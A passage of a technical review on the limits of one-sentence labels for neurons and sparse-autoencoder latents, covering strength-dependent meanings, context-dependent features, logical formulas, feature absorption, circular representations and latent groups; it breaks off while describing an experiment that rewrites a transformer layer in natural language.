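|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of an eruption | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Bread recipe | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Bakery on a volcano's slopes | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 or 3 | 12 |
| Bus timetable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with actual | | 0.96 | 0.78 | 1.00 if the higher range wins | 0.97 |

The label that leaves out baking gets a better correlation than the one that includes it, because predicting that the feature is as active on a bread recipe as on an eruption is a larger error than predicting that it is inactive. A yes-or-no test would score the longer label higher, since it is right about all four texts. The exact scores depend on how common each kind of text is, but a pipeline that chooses labels by correlation can discard a weaker meaning even after the explainer has found it.

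Both rows of the range table apply to the text about the bakery on the volcano, so the table needs an extra rule for that case. The weighted sum has a built-in rule, addition, but it is wrong for this feature. If the actual activation on that text were 12, the weighted sum would be exactly right and the range table would be wrong.

The formats also suit different uses. Someone who sees an activation of 3 and wants to know what it means can look it up in the range table and find baking. The weighted sum is ambiguous for this purpose, because a 3 could come from a text about baking or from one with a one-in-three chance of being about a volcano. It works better for predicting the activation from the text.

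One English sentence could describe such a feature almost completely. "Strongly active on volcanoes and weakly on baking" leaves out only the exact numbers. The one-sentence limit forces explainers to omit such information only when a feature has too many meanings to list. Explainers rarely receive the examples that would reveal a second meaning at low strengths, since even PRISM samples only from the top percentile. Semantic regexes have no term for strength, so they could list baking but not mark it as weaker.

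### Whether the ranges are real

K-means always returns as many groups as the researcher asks for. If activations were spread evenly between 0 and 10, it would divide them into five ranges of width 2, although nothing changes at 2, 4, 6 or 8. La Rosa and colleagues chose clustering to keep activations with the same meaning together, but the algorithm groups them by value alone, without using the images. A neuron that responds gradually to a single concept would still receive five formulas.

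In the untrained network, every range had a generic formula, so the more specific formulas in the trained network can't come from the method alone. With more than five clusters, fewer than about 30 percent of the formulas were new. This is mild evidence that the formulas reflect something stable in the neuron, but it doesn't show where the boundaries between meanings are, if there are any.

The ranges that Haider and colleagues used don't have this weakness, because they come from labelled classes. But the classes may differ in ways their labels don't describe. If sports stories were shorter than business stories, a neuron that tracks text length would get a separate range for each. Labelled classes also can't reveal a concept that nobody included in the dataset.

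### From neurons to latents

Most of this evidence is about neurons, which researchers already expect to mix concepts. Haider and colleagues ran one preliminary test on latents, using the DBPedia categories and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. For each category, they took the latents that were active on at least 10% of its texts and kept the 20% with the highest activations. This left 81 latents from the dictionary of about 16,000 and 59 from the dictionary of about 65,000.

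Masking only a range of activations again harmed the other categories somewhat less than masking the whole latent. Their accuracy fell by 14.0 points instead of 16.9 with the smaller dictionary, and by 9.8 instead of 17.5 with the larger one. Perplexity rose by 1.0 instead of 9.5, and by 0.3 instead of 6.2. Haider and colleagues conclude that latents still contain mixtures of related concepts. But masking a range also leaves more activations unchanged, so the objection to the neuron experiment applies here too. The experiment also favoured latents that are active on many texts, which may be more mixed than a random sample.

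A latent can be weakly active on a different concept because that concept's direction is partly aligned with the latent's reading direction. If the labelled concept is fully aligned with the reading direction and produces an activation of 10, a concept of the same size with a cosine of 0.3 would produce 3, ignoring the constant that the autoencoder subtracts. Training discourages such activations but may not remove them all. A label could describe them, but they would be a flaw in the dictionary rather than a second use of the feature by the model.

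The inputs that activate a latent may vary more with activation strength than its effect does. A latent adds the same direction to the model's state whether its activation is 3 or 9, so it directly promotes the same tokens, only more or less strongly. A latent that activates on both volcanoes and baking would therefore promote the same tokens in both cases, although later layers could still respond differently to small and large activations.

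### Separating faint cases, second meanings and noise

To tell the three explanations apart, researchers could sample latents at random and collect equal numbers of texts from several levels of activation. An explainer would write one description from the strongest texts and another from the weak ones. Researchers would then test how well each description distinguishes new weakly activating texts from similar texts that don't activate the latent.

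| Weak activations are | Description from strong texts | Description from weak texts |
|---|---|---|
| Fainter cases of the same concept | Works | Works, and has a similar meaning |
| A different concept | Fails | Works |
| Noise | Fails | Fails |

The inactive texts must be similar in subject and length to the active ones, or a vague description could pass by matching a common type of text. Researchers should also move the boundaries between levels to see whether the results depend on them. They could also shuffle the activation strengths among the active texts and repeat the procedure. An explainer would still write a description for each level, so only differences that disappear after shuffling would count as evidence that meaning depends on strength.

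Even if both descriptions failed, the weak activations might not be noise, because the explainer may have missed the pattern. As with dense latents, researchers could check by comparing the effect of removing the weak activations with the effect of equally large random changes. A label can safely ignore the weak activations if removing them matters no more than the random changes. If removing them matters much more, the latent needs a better description at low strengths.

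## Features whose meaning depends on the surrounding text

If a feature is active on "left" in political writing but not in directions to a bus station, its label can include the context. Semantic regexes have a modifier for this purpose. Context causes more trouble when a feature seems to mean something different in each collection of texts researchers examine, or when it has no constant meaning and stands for whatever the current text is about.

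### Triggers far back in the text

Even when a feature follows a fixed rule, the explainer may not see the words that the rule depends on. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small that respond to the general character of the preceding text, such as whether it is about astronomy or religion. Gibson worked out what activates them from the weights of the model's attention heads. The share of attention that a head gives to the token at position i is roughly

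attention(i) = pos(i) · content(i) / Σⱼ pos(j) · content(j)

Here pos depends on where the token is and content on which token it is. Six of the heads spread their attention over a long stretch of text and have only a weak preference for particular tokens. The sum in the denominator therefore averages over many tokens and changes fairly little from one text to another. Gibson measured it on a single text and treated it as a constant. Each token in the vocabulary then makes a fixed contribution c to a given neuron, and the six heads together do little more than keep a weighted count:

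effect ≈ Σᵢ pos(i) · c(tokenᵢ)

For one neuron, the highest contributions come from tokens such as "favour", "centre", "London" and "Sydney", and the lowest from "favor", "center", "Texas" and "baseball". Gibson describes it as distinguishing Commonwealth from American English. The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so a researcher who looked for activations only there would have missed it.

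On 1,000 web texts, this calculation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the six heads' actual contributions. It was less accurate for text with an unusual share of words like "the" and "of", such as the Bible. The test checks the arithmetic but not the labels, and covers only the first layer.

"Active on text in Commonwealth English" is a short and apparently good label for this neuron. But when Gibson had the language model DeepSeek R1 name the neurons from their top 50 tokens, it called this one "UK Culture and Governance", even though the list contained evidence for the better label, including Sydney, Melbourne and a lot of British spelling.

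The excerpts given to an explainer may not contain the evidence it needs. Suppose a neuron responds to British text, in which one token in 100 is distinctively British. A 32-token excerpt has a 72 percent chance of containing no such token (0.99³² ≈ 0.72), compared with less than 1 percent for a 500-token excerpt. Of 40 short excerpts, about 29 would show the neuron activating on ordinary words with nothing visible to explain why, and the explainer might conclude that the neuron responds to common words.

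Short excerpts can also make a correct label score poorly. If a scoring model answers yes only when an excerpt contains a British token, it will accept 28 percent of the active excerpts and reject all the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.64. Most of the error would disappear if the scoring model were also given the preceding 500 tokens, though this error could easily be mistaken for a limit of the one-sentence description.

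### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Researchers ran into a different problem with context before they used language models to write labels. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence, they took the final-layer state of a special token often used to summarize the whole sentence, and treated each of the state's 768 numbers as a neuron.

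The Quora sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from the question-answering dataset began with dates and described historical events. Those from the novels described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections would have found a simple pattern and probably trusted it.

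To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, and in 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. They also found one in 82 percent of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

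Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the arrangement of BERT's states. Sentences from each collection occupy their own region, and sentences near each other tend to be about similar things. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, even if the direction doesn't encode what they have in common. The annotators may also have seen patterns that weren't there, since some found patterns much more often than others.

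Some directions had a more constant link with the text. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of pairs of a common word and a neuron showed a steady trend, meaning that the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased. Under 2 percent showed a steady trend in all four collections, so most of these links hold only for some kinds of text.

A label based on one collection can be accurate there and wrong everywhere else, but this doesn't show that a sentence can't describe the neuron. Using more varied text could help, though pooling the collections may not be enough. In 62 percent of the comparisons between two collections, the ten highest activations in one were all higher than any in the other, so the top ten from the pooled text would all come from the same collection. It would be better to show the explainer the strongest excerpts from each collection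 separately, and to test the label on a collection the explainer hasn't seen.

Gibson argues that working from weights makes an analysis less vulnerable to this illusion. That seems right for the list of tokens that raise or lower a neuron's activation. But someone still has to decide what the tokens have in common, and "UK Culture and Governance" shows that this step can go wrong.

### Latents that follow the topic

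Sun and colleagues found dense latents in Gemma 2 2B whose apparent meaning differs from one text to the next. These context-binding latents are active on long runs of consecutive tokens, particularly in the middle layers. They come in opposed pairs, and the active latent of a pair often switches when the topic changes. In one text, latent 7541 seemed to be active on facts about a casino, and its opposite, latent 2009, on the search for a buyer. In another, latent 7541 seemed to be active on healthcare and latent 2009 on a press conference.

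Sun and colleagues suspected that the model uses such a pair to keep track of which idea is currently active. They tested this by steering the model:

1. Gemma read at least 400 tokens of web text, ending at a line break.
2. The researchers collected the phrases of at least five tokens on which each latent had been active in that text.
3. Gemma continued the text once without steering and once steered towards each latent. To steer, the researchers removed both latents' directions from the model's state and added the chosen one at twice the strength it had shown earlier in the text.
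4. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whether each continuation was more like the phrases for one latent, more like those for the other, or unclear.

The score for a pair is the percentage of changes in the judge's verdict under steering that went in the intended direction. If steering had no effect, about half of the changes would go that way by chance. Sun and colleagues counted a pair as context-binding if its score was above 75 percent.

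They then had the judge compare continuations with phrases from other texts that had activated the same latents. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge answered "unclear" in 53 to 80 percent of cases, compared with 2.4 to 5.1 percent when the phrases came from the same text.

Steering towards latent 7541 seems to favour casinos in one text and healthcare in another. This is good evidence that steering towards this latent brings up ideas from the text the model is reading. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, by contrast, should push the model towards the bridge in any text.

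### Whether the pairs have a constant meaning after all

Sun and colleagues caution that these latents may still have a constant meaning that is too abstract to recognise. Suppose latent 7541 marked background information and latent 2009 marked the latest news. In the texts above, facts about the casino and healthcare could be background, and the search for a buyer and the press conference could be news. A judge comparing a continuation about the casino with phrases about healthcare might well answer "unclear" because the subjects have so little in common.

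The high rate of unclear verdicts therefore fits both explanations. The other 20 to 47 percent of cases, in which the judge chose a side, would be more informative. If those verdicts agreed with the steering much more than half the time, the latents would have something in common across texts. Sun and colleagues report only how often the verdict was unclear.

Sun and colleagues had Gemini write labels for latent 7541 from five examples at a time. The labels were specific when the examples came from a single text, such as one about the band Greta Van Fleet and another about trauma in children, and vague when they came from different texts, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". They point out that some loss of detail is to be expected for any feature, because phrases from one text share its subject.

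Four of the ten vague labels mention specific entities or concepts. This wording may partly reflect a constant meaning, or a language model may default to it when its examples have nothing else in common. Researchers could test this by giving a reader a candidate meaning, such as "background information as opposed to the latest news", and new texts divided into passages. If the reader did better than chance at predicting which latent of the pair is active on each passage, the candidate would capture at least part of a constant meaning.

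### What "marks the current topic" can predict

If a latent has no constant meaning, the best label may be something like "marks the current topic". From this label, a reader can predict that the latent will be active for long runs of text, switch on or off when the topic changes, and push the model towards a topic already in the text when used for steering. But the reader can't predict which topic will activate it.

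In an invented example, the first 500 tokens of each text are about one topic and the next 500 are about another. One latent of a pair is active on one half of the text and its opposite is active on the other half, with either order equally likely. A reader who knows the label can find the boundary perfectly but has to guess which latent goes with which topic. The reader predicts every token correctly in half of the texts and none in the rest, so the average accuracy is 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin for every token.

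If the reader learned which latent was active on one token of each text, all the other predictions would be correct, so the label lacks only one bit of information per text. If the assignment were arbitrary, no fixed description could supply that bit, whether it was a longer sentence, a list of descriptions, or a program that didn't run the model itself. A description of the model's state at a single moment avoids this problem because it only has to fit one text.

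Pronouns work in a similar way. A dictionary can define "she", but nobody can tell from the definition whom the word refers to in a particular story. Readers use rules to work that out, and the latents may follow rules too. For example, one latent might always represent the topic that comes first. Researchers could test this by reversing the order of two passages and checking whether the latents swap topics. If they did, a slightly longer sentence would be enough to describe each one.

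The label also doesn't identify a particular context-binding latent, because it would fit all 11 of the highest-scoring pairs, including three in layer 12. Many texts have more than two topics, so a reader would also need to know how a single pair divides them.

The label "marks the current topic" is therefore poor for predicting activations, but it is useful for warning people who search for features that this one isn't tied to a single subject. Without that warning, a researcher who found latent 7541 under "casinos" might use it to monitor for gambling and get alerts about healthcare instead.

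### Whether the dictionary is at fault

The way autoencoders are trained may contribute to the problem. Lubana, Rager and colleagues show in *Priors in Time* (2025) that the usual training objective treats the concepts at each token as independent of those at other tokens. In the models they studied, they could reconstruct up to 80 percent of the variation in a state from the states at the preceding 500 tokens. A topic that continues for a page is part of this shared information, but an ordinary autoencoder has to encode it again at every token.

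One proposal is to split each state into a part that is predictable from the earlier text and a part that is new. The new part can go through the usual labelling pipeline. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) take a related approach in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They train high-level latents to keep similar activations on neighbouring tokens, and report smoother and more coherent concepts.

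In a dictionary of this kind, separate latents for casinos and healthcare could each have a short, constant label. But if the model itself uses one direction for whichever topic is current, separate latents would make the dictionary easier to label while hiding how the model works. Training both kinds of dictionary on the layers where Sun and colleagues found their pairs, and steering with the results, would help show whether the model does this.

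### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Some directions can reverse their apparent meaning within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with both possible answers. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish true answers from false ones by the model's state at the word "Yes" or "No". They then measured how well the classifier separated the answers to other questions:

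margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

Here φ is the classifier's score for an answer to question q. The margin is positive if true answers tend to score higher and negative if the direction has reversed.

A short exchange in which the user declared it "opposite day" made the margin negative. The classifier might have learned which answer the situation called for rather than which was true, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a new one that also worked on opposite day. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model is conscious, and another in which it praises the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth with the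 speaker.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't assume that the latents of a sparse autoencoder keep the same meaning throughout a text. However, they tested directions found by a classifier rather than latents, and used only a few conversations and concepts. A constant description may also be possible. "What the current speaker would treat as true" seems to fit most of these results, and Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation based on role-play. Someone who read the conversation could use that description to predict when the direction will reverse, but would predict wrongly using the label "factual".

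A feature's effects on the model's output may be harder to describe in one sentence. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction could change the model's answers in opposite ways at different points in a conversation. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) looked for the direction that best promotes words related to a concept in each context, and found that this direction kept only 10 to 40 percent of its alignment with the concept in other contexts. A latent's direction is fixed, so the latent might still have a weaker effect that is consistent across contexts. But a label such as "promotes words about war" needs testing in several contexts before anyone relies on it for steering.

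## Features that combine several conditions

A feature that is active on "left" in political writing depends on both a word and a context, and a short phrase can state the two together. Other combinations are harder to put into one sentence:

| Combination | Example | What a longer version needs |
|---|---|---|
| And | Questions about cooking | A word or phrase for each condition |
| Sequence | "Stop" after "don't" | A phrase for each step |
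| Or | Recipes or legal clauses | A new item for each case, unless one word covers them all |
| Not | Web addresses without "twitter" | A phrase for each excluded category |
| Exception | Words beginning with S, except "short" | A new item for each exception |

Adding a condition with "and" is usually worth the extra words in a description, because each condition rules out many texts. Alternatives joined by "or" can be described briefly only when they share a name, such as "days of the week" for Monday, Tuesday and the rest.

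It is often unclear how many exceptions a label should list. Suppose a feature is active on 950 of the 1,000 words that begin with S, all equally common, and the 50 exceptions follow no pattern. "Words beginning with S" has perfect recall and a precision of 0.95. Each exception added to the label, such as "except 'short'", raises the precision by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A complete label has to list all 50, but adding any one of them would barely raise an explainer's score.

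### Descriptions as logical formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, introduced the idea of describing neurons with formulas built from AND, OR and NOT. They studied a layer of 512 neurons in ResNet-18, using photographs with annotations that show where each of 1,105 concepts appears. For each neuron, they took the image regions with the top 0.5 percent of activations and searched for the formula that covered the same regions. They measured the match by intersection over union:

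IoU = area covered by both / area covered by either

The search started from single concepts, added one concept at a time and kept the ten best formulas at each step. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, and changed little with longer ones. The score couldn't have fallen, because the search could keep a shorter formula. An IoU of 0.099 is equivalent to an F1 score of only 0.18, so most of the behaviour remained unexplained.

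Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons and their ten-concept formulas by hand. They judged that 69 percent responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

A simple neuron can have a long formula. The best one-concept description of neuron 106 was "bullring", while the best ten-concept description was a list of eight sports grounds, from bullrings to badminton courts, that excluded football fields and railings. "Sports fields other than football fields" is much shorter and means nearly the same thing. Another neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", because the neuron responds to vertical rails and the dataset had no annotation for them. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) addresses this problem by having a model generate the annotations, so that users can add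 missing concepts.

The search can also miss a better formula. According to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), checking every formula in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, which is too many to be practical.

Formulas have a clearer advantage over English when they mix AND, OR and NOT. Mu and Andreas tested a second network, which judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They describe one of its neurons as

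((((NOT second:man) AND first:man) OR second:eating) AND (NOT first:woman)) OR second:dancing

Here "first:man" means that the first sentence contains the word "man". In English, the neuron is active if the first sentence mentions a man and the second doesn't, or the second mentions eating, but the first doesn't mention a woman, or the second mentions dancing. The brackets in the formula show that the condition about a woman doesn't apply to dancing, but a reader can't tell this from the English version. For this network, the scores were still rising when formulas contained more than 30 concepts, which is too many to follow in one sentence.

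### Exceptions that come from other latents

Sparse autoencoders can themselves create exceptions to a one-sentence description. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found latents that seem to represent a general concept but are inactive on particular examples of it, because a more specific latent activates instead. They call this absorption.

Chanin and colleagues looked for it in Gemma 2 2B using a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. The prompts gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe to recognise from the model's state at the word whether the word started with that letter. They then found the latent whose reading direction was closest to the probe's. None of the dictionaries had latents as accurate as the probes.

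In a layer 3 dictionary of about 16,000 entries, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S and had an F1 score of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether latent 1085 also carries information about the first letter. Its dictionary direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But its activation on "short" is about five times latent 6510's usual activation, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the state as latent 6510 usually does. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the researchers deleted the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing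 the latent no longer had a significant effect.

The training penalty explains why absorption happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the model's state for the word "short" is their sum. Two separate latents would reconstruct it with an activation of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent that points along the sum needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. The "starts with S" latent then has to stay off, because it would add that direction a second time. Absorption therefore lowers both the number of active latents and their total activation without worsening the reconstruction.

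Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each. They then changed the data so that one feature, present in 5 percent of inputs, occurred only with another, present in 25 percent. The latent for the more common feature stopped activating whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing its feature.

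Absorption occurred in every dictionary the researchers tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some for Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. The measure also doesn't work after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token.

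As with the web addresses that contain "twitter", activating excerpts don't show these exceptions. Even an explainer that accounted for absorption would have trouble writing the label. It could list the absorbed words, but the list would have no obvious end. Or it could write "words beginning with S, unless a more specific latent takes over". That label is short and accurate, but a reader can't apply it without knowing what other latents the dictionary contains.

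The missing information is therefore in the dictionary. Someone with access to it could look for other active latents that contain the "starts with S" direction, but someone with only the label would be misled. Chanin and colleagues worry especially about using latents to detect bias or deception, because a latent might miss the cases that are common enough to have their own latent.

### Training at several sizes at once

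Matryoshka training, in which the first part of a dictionary has to reconstruct the state without the rest, can reduce absorption. If the first part has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", the "starts with S" latent has to be active on "short" for the first part to reconstruct that word well. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this on artificial data in which some features occur only when others do. A standard autoencoder showed absorption, while a Matryoshka autoencoder with the same number of latents recovered the true features.

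The method also helps on a real model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises results from SAEBench, a set of standard tests. In these tests, Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B had substantially less absorption than other types and still reconstructed the states competitively. The paper adds that the method does not fully solve the problems of sparse autoencoders. But if retraining the dictionary can make "starts with S" accurate, the one-sentence format did not cause the original error.

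Some apparent exceptions may come from mislabeling the general latent. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated the first-letter test on 36 SAEBench dictionaries. For each letter, they took the least active latent that covered at least 70 percent of the tokens beginning with it. This latent matched the letter closely in only 5 percent of cases. For example, the latent for B was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so a better description might be "the letter near the start".

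In one dictionary, the latent for S did not activate on 682 tokens that begin with S. Of these, 306 activated a latent for the fragment "st", which also covers "estanding". That latent isn't a special case of "starts with S", because many of its tokens begin with another letter. Across the dictionaries, nearly all the absorbing latents likewise overlapped only partly with the general latent, whereas in the artificial data the specific feature never occurred without the general one.

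Zhang and colleagues also studied dictionaries that keep only a fixed number of latents active on each token. In these, the general latent's score was usually high enough to activate it, but other latents scored higher and filled the available places. Even a perfect description of the letters that raise a latent's score wouldn't be enough to predict its activations in such a dictionary, because they also depend on the other latents' scores.

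### Days and months in a circle

With absorption, the dictionary still has a latent for the general concept, even if that latent has gaps, but some concepts may not correspond to any single latent. Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for representations that need at least two numbers, none of which makes sense by itself, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024).

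Not every pair of numbers qualifies. Latitude and longitude would be two separate features if they varied independently, so that

p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b)

Engels and colleagues call a representation irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into separate features that are either independent or never active together. Points on a circle are irreducible because the horizontal position restricts the vertical one, and both are usually nonzero.

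A sparse autoencoder could reconstruct a circle from a few latents that are active together, but the sparsity penalty discourages this. It is more likely to learn many latents with similar directions, each covering part of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents with similar directions and reconstructed the model's states from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

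The researchers then tested whether models use these circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". At the word "Monday", they moved the model's internal state to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the state with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire state with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle evidently contains most of the information about the starting day that the model needs.

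But the model may calculate the answer by ordinary addition instead of moving around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they transferred the relevant part of the model's state to an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum more than 60 percent of the time, if answers exactly 100 too high are counted as correct. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, which track the sum in repeating cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10. A neuron with a cycle of 10 should respond similarly to sums of 4 and 14, although the answers are April and February. An explainer that compared only month names would find no pattern, while "the last digit of the sum" would be a short and much better label.

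Separate labels may also describe the weekday circle better than its shape suggests. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the state towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the effect in Llama 3.1 8B but found it small. Times of day moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours.

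After Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that the context gives to all seven days, the states formed seven clusters in natural text too. If there are only seven positions, seven short labels can identify them all. They leave out only that Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday, which most readers would guess. The argument for describing the whole group is stronger for concepts with a continuous range, such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues did not test.

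It is also unclear how common such groups are. The three circles in GPT-2 small ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups on a measure of irreducibility, but Engels and colleagues found few other groups they could interpret.

### Concepts as overlaps between latents

Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of inputs, and compare the sets that people have names for with the sets that activate each latent. One latent may cover several human concepts, and a human concept may consist of the inputs that activate several latents at once.

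In an invented example, two latents each respond to two subjects:

| Text about | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tigers | Active | Active |
| Cars | Active | Inactive |
| Bread | Inactive | Active |
| Anything else | Inactive | Inactive |

If an explainer labels both latents "tigers" and all the subjects are equally common, each label misses half of its latent's activations, for an F1 score of 0.67. But the two latents are active together on all texts about tigers and on no others. When only one of them is active, the text is about cars or bread, depending on which latent it is.

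"Tigers or cars" and "tigers or bread" are also exact labels, so one sentence is enough to describe each of these latents. One sentence is too short when many latents combine in this way. Ten latents have 1,023 combinations in which at least one is active. If each combination stood for a different subject, each latent would be active on 512 subjects, too many to list in a sentence. A single combination would still have a short description, but a complete catalogue would have 1,023 entries instead of ten. Describing combinations therefore doesn't reduce the total amount of description needed, and mainly helps a researcher who wants to find one subject.

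Zhang and colleagues explain geometrically why several latents may be necessary. Before any competition between latents, a latent's activation on a state x is

a = max(0, w · x + b)

where w is the latent's reading direction and b is a constant. The latent is therefore active on one side of a flat boundary. If other concepts surround a concept on all sides, no single boundary can separate it from them, but several boundaries can enclose it. Even this fails if something else lies in between the concept's own examples, because the enclosed region always includes the points between them.

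In artificial data with a surrounded concept, the best single latent had an F1 score of 0.41, while the overlap of seven latents scored 0.89. Gains on real data varied more. Five latents raised the score from 0.45 to 0.77 for photographs of tench, a kind of fish, but three latents raised it only from 0.54 to 0.59 for sentences from one-star reviews. When Zhang and colleagues also considered dictionaries in which latents compete for a fixed number of places, 12 of the 15 concepts reached their best score with a single latent. Whether a concept needs several latents can therefore depend on the type of dictionary as well as on the concept.

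The researchers also looked for new meanings in the overlaps between pairs of latents for Gemma 2 2B. One latent covers forms of "add" and another covers verbs related to sorting. Both are active on "add", "insert" and "delete", and a rule for this overlap had an F1 score of 0.94. Rules scored above 0.7 for 31 percent of the overlaps. For tokens that activated one latent but not the other, rules reached that score in only 1 to 4 percent of cases. This fits the earlier argument about exceptions, since the tokens left after removing another latent's tokens rarely have much in common.

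### Labelling the group

Both latents in the tiger example have mixed meanings, but a concept can also need several latents when each has a good label. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B and found some latents that respond to the last digit of a year and others that carry information about its decade. A reader would need both "years ending in 7" and "the 1980s" to identify 1987. In texts that mention each year of the century equally often, either latent alone would correctly indicate 1987 only one time in ten.

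A longer label for the first latent wouldn't help much. It could list 1907, 1917 and so on, but it couldn't give the decade, because the latent doesn't encode it. "These latents together represent the year" would be a short, useful description of the group. Bhalla and colleagues argue that researchers who inspect such latents separately will find no meaning in them, or the wrong one. That seems too strong for latents such as "years ending in 7", but it is a fair warning about latents that cover a less obvious part of a concept.

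Finding the groups is difficult. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs and 733 billion sets of three. Bhalla and colleagues narrow the search by fitting a model of which latents are active together:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, hᵢ accounts for how often it is active, and the first sum includes each pair once. A large positive J means that two latents are active together more often than their own frequencies and the other latents would explain. A large negative J means that they tend not to be active together, as would be the case for latents that represent different parts of the same range.

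This method found groups for temperature, colour, political bias and the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. In a small test on nine latents for days, colours and temperature, it separated the three concepts better than comparing the latents' directions did. Bhalla and colleagues still describe such grouping as a workaround, because latents with mixed meanings obscure the pattern.

Researchers could test whether labelling latents one at a time is the problem by giving two readers descriptions of the same group of latents, with the same total word count. One reader would get a separate label for each latent, and the other would get one description of the group with a note on each latent's place in it. Both would then predict every latent's activations on new text. If the reader with the group description predicted better, separate labels would be a worse use of the same number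 of words. If both readers made the same errors even with more words, the cause might be missing knowledge about the dictionary, as with absorption, or activations that follow no pattern.

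## What happens when descriptions replace the features

If labels contain everything that matters about a set of features, a model should be able to run on the labels. Researchers can test this by replacing the computed activations with a simulator's predictions from the labels. This test is stricter than a correlation or detection score because the model can get worse if the labels omit anything it needs.

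In 2023, Bills and colleagues replaced the activations of one neuron at a time with activations simulated from its description. They compared how much this changed the model's output with how much the output changed when they used the neuron's average activation instead. Atkinson and Feucht call this measure, ablation scoring, the gold standard. But the model's other neurons still had their real activations, so the test gives little evidence about whether a model could run on descriptions.

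### Rewriting one layer

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, replaced a whole feedforward layer, a part of the model that processes each token separately. They used Pythia 160M, a small language model, and went through five steps:

1. They trained a transcoder, a dictionary that reads the layer's input and reproduces its output. It has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active on each token.
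2. An explainer wrote a one-sentence description of each latent from texts that activate it.
3. Llama 3 8B read a description and a text, and rated from 0 to 9 how strongly the latent should be active on the last token. The prediction was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave to each.
4. Paulo and Belrose rescaled each latent's predictions to match how often and how strongly it is normally active, then kept the 32 highest predictions for each text.
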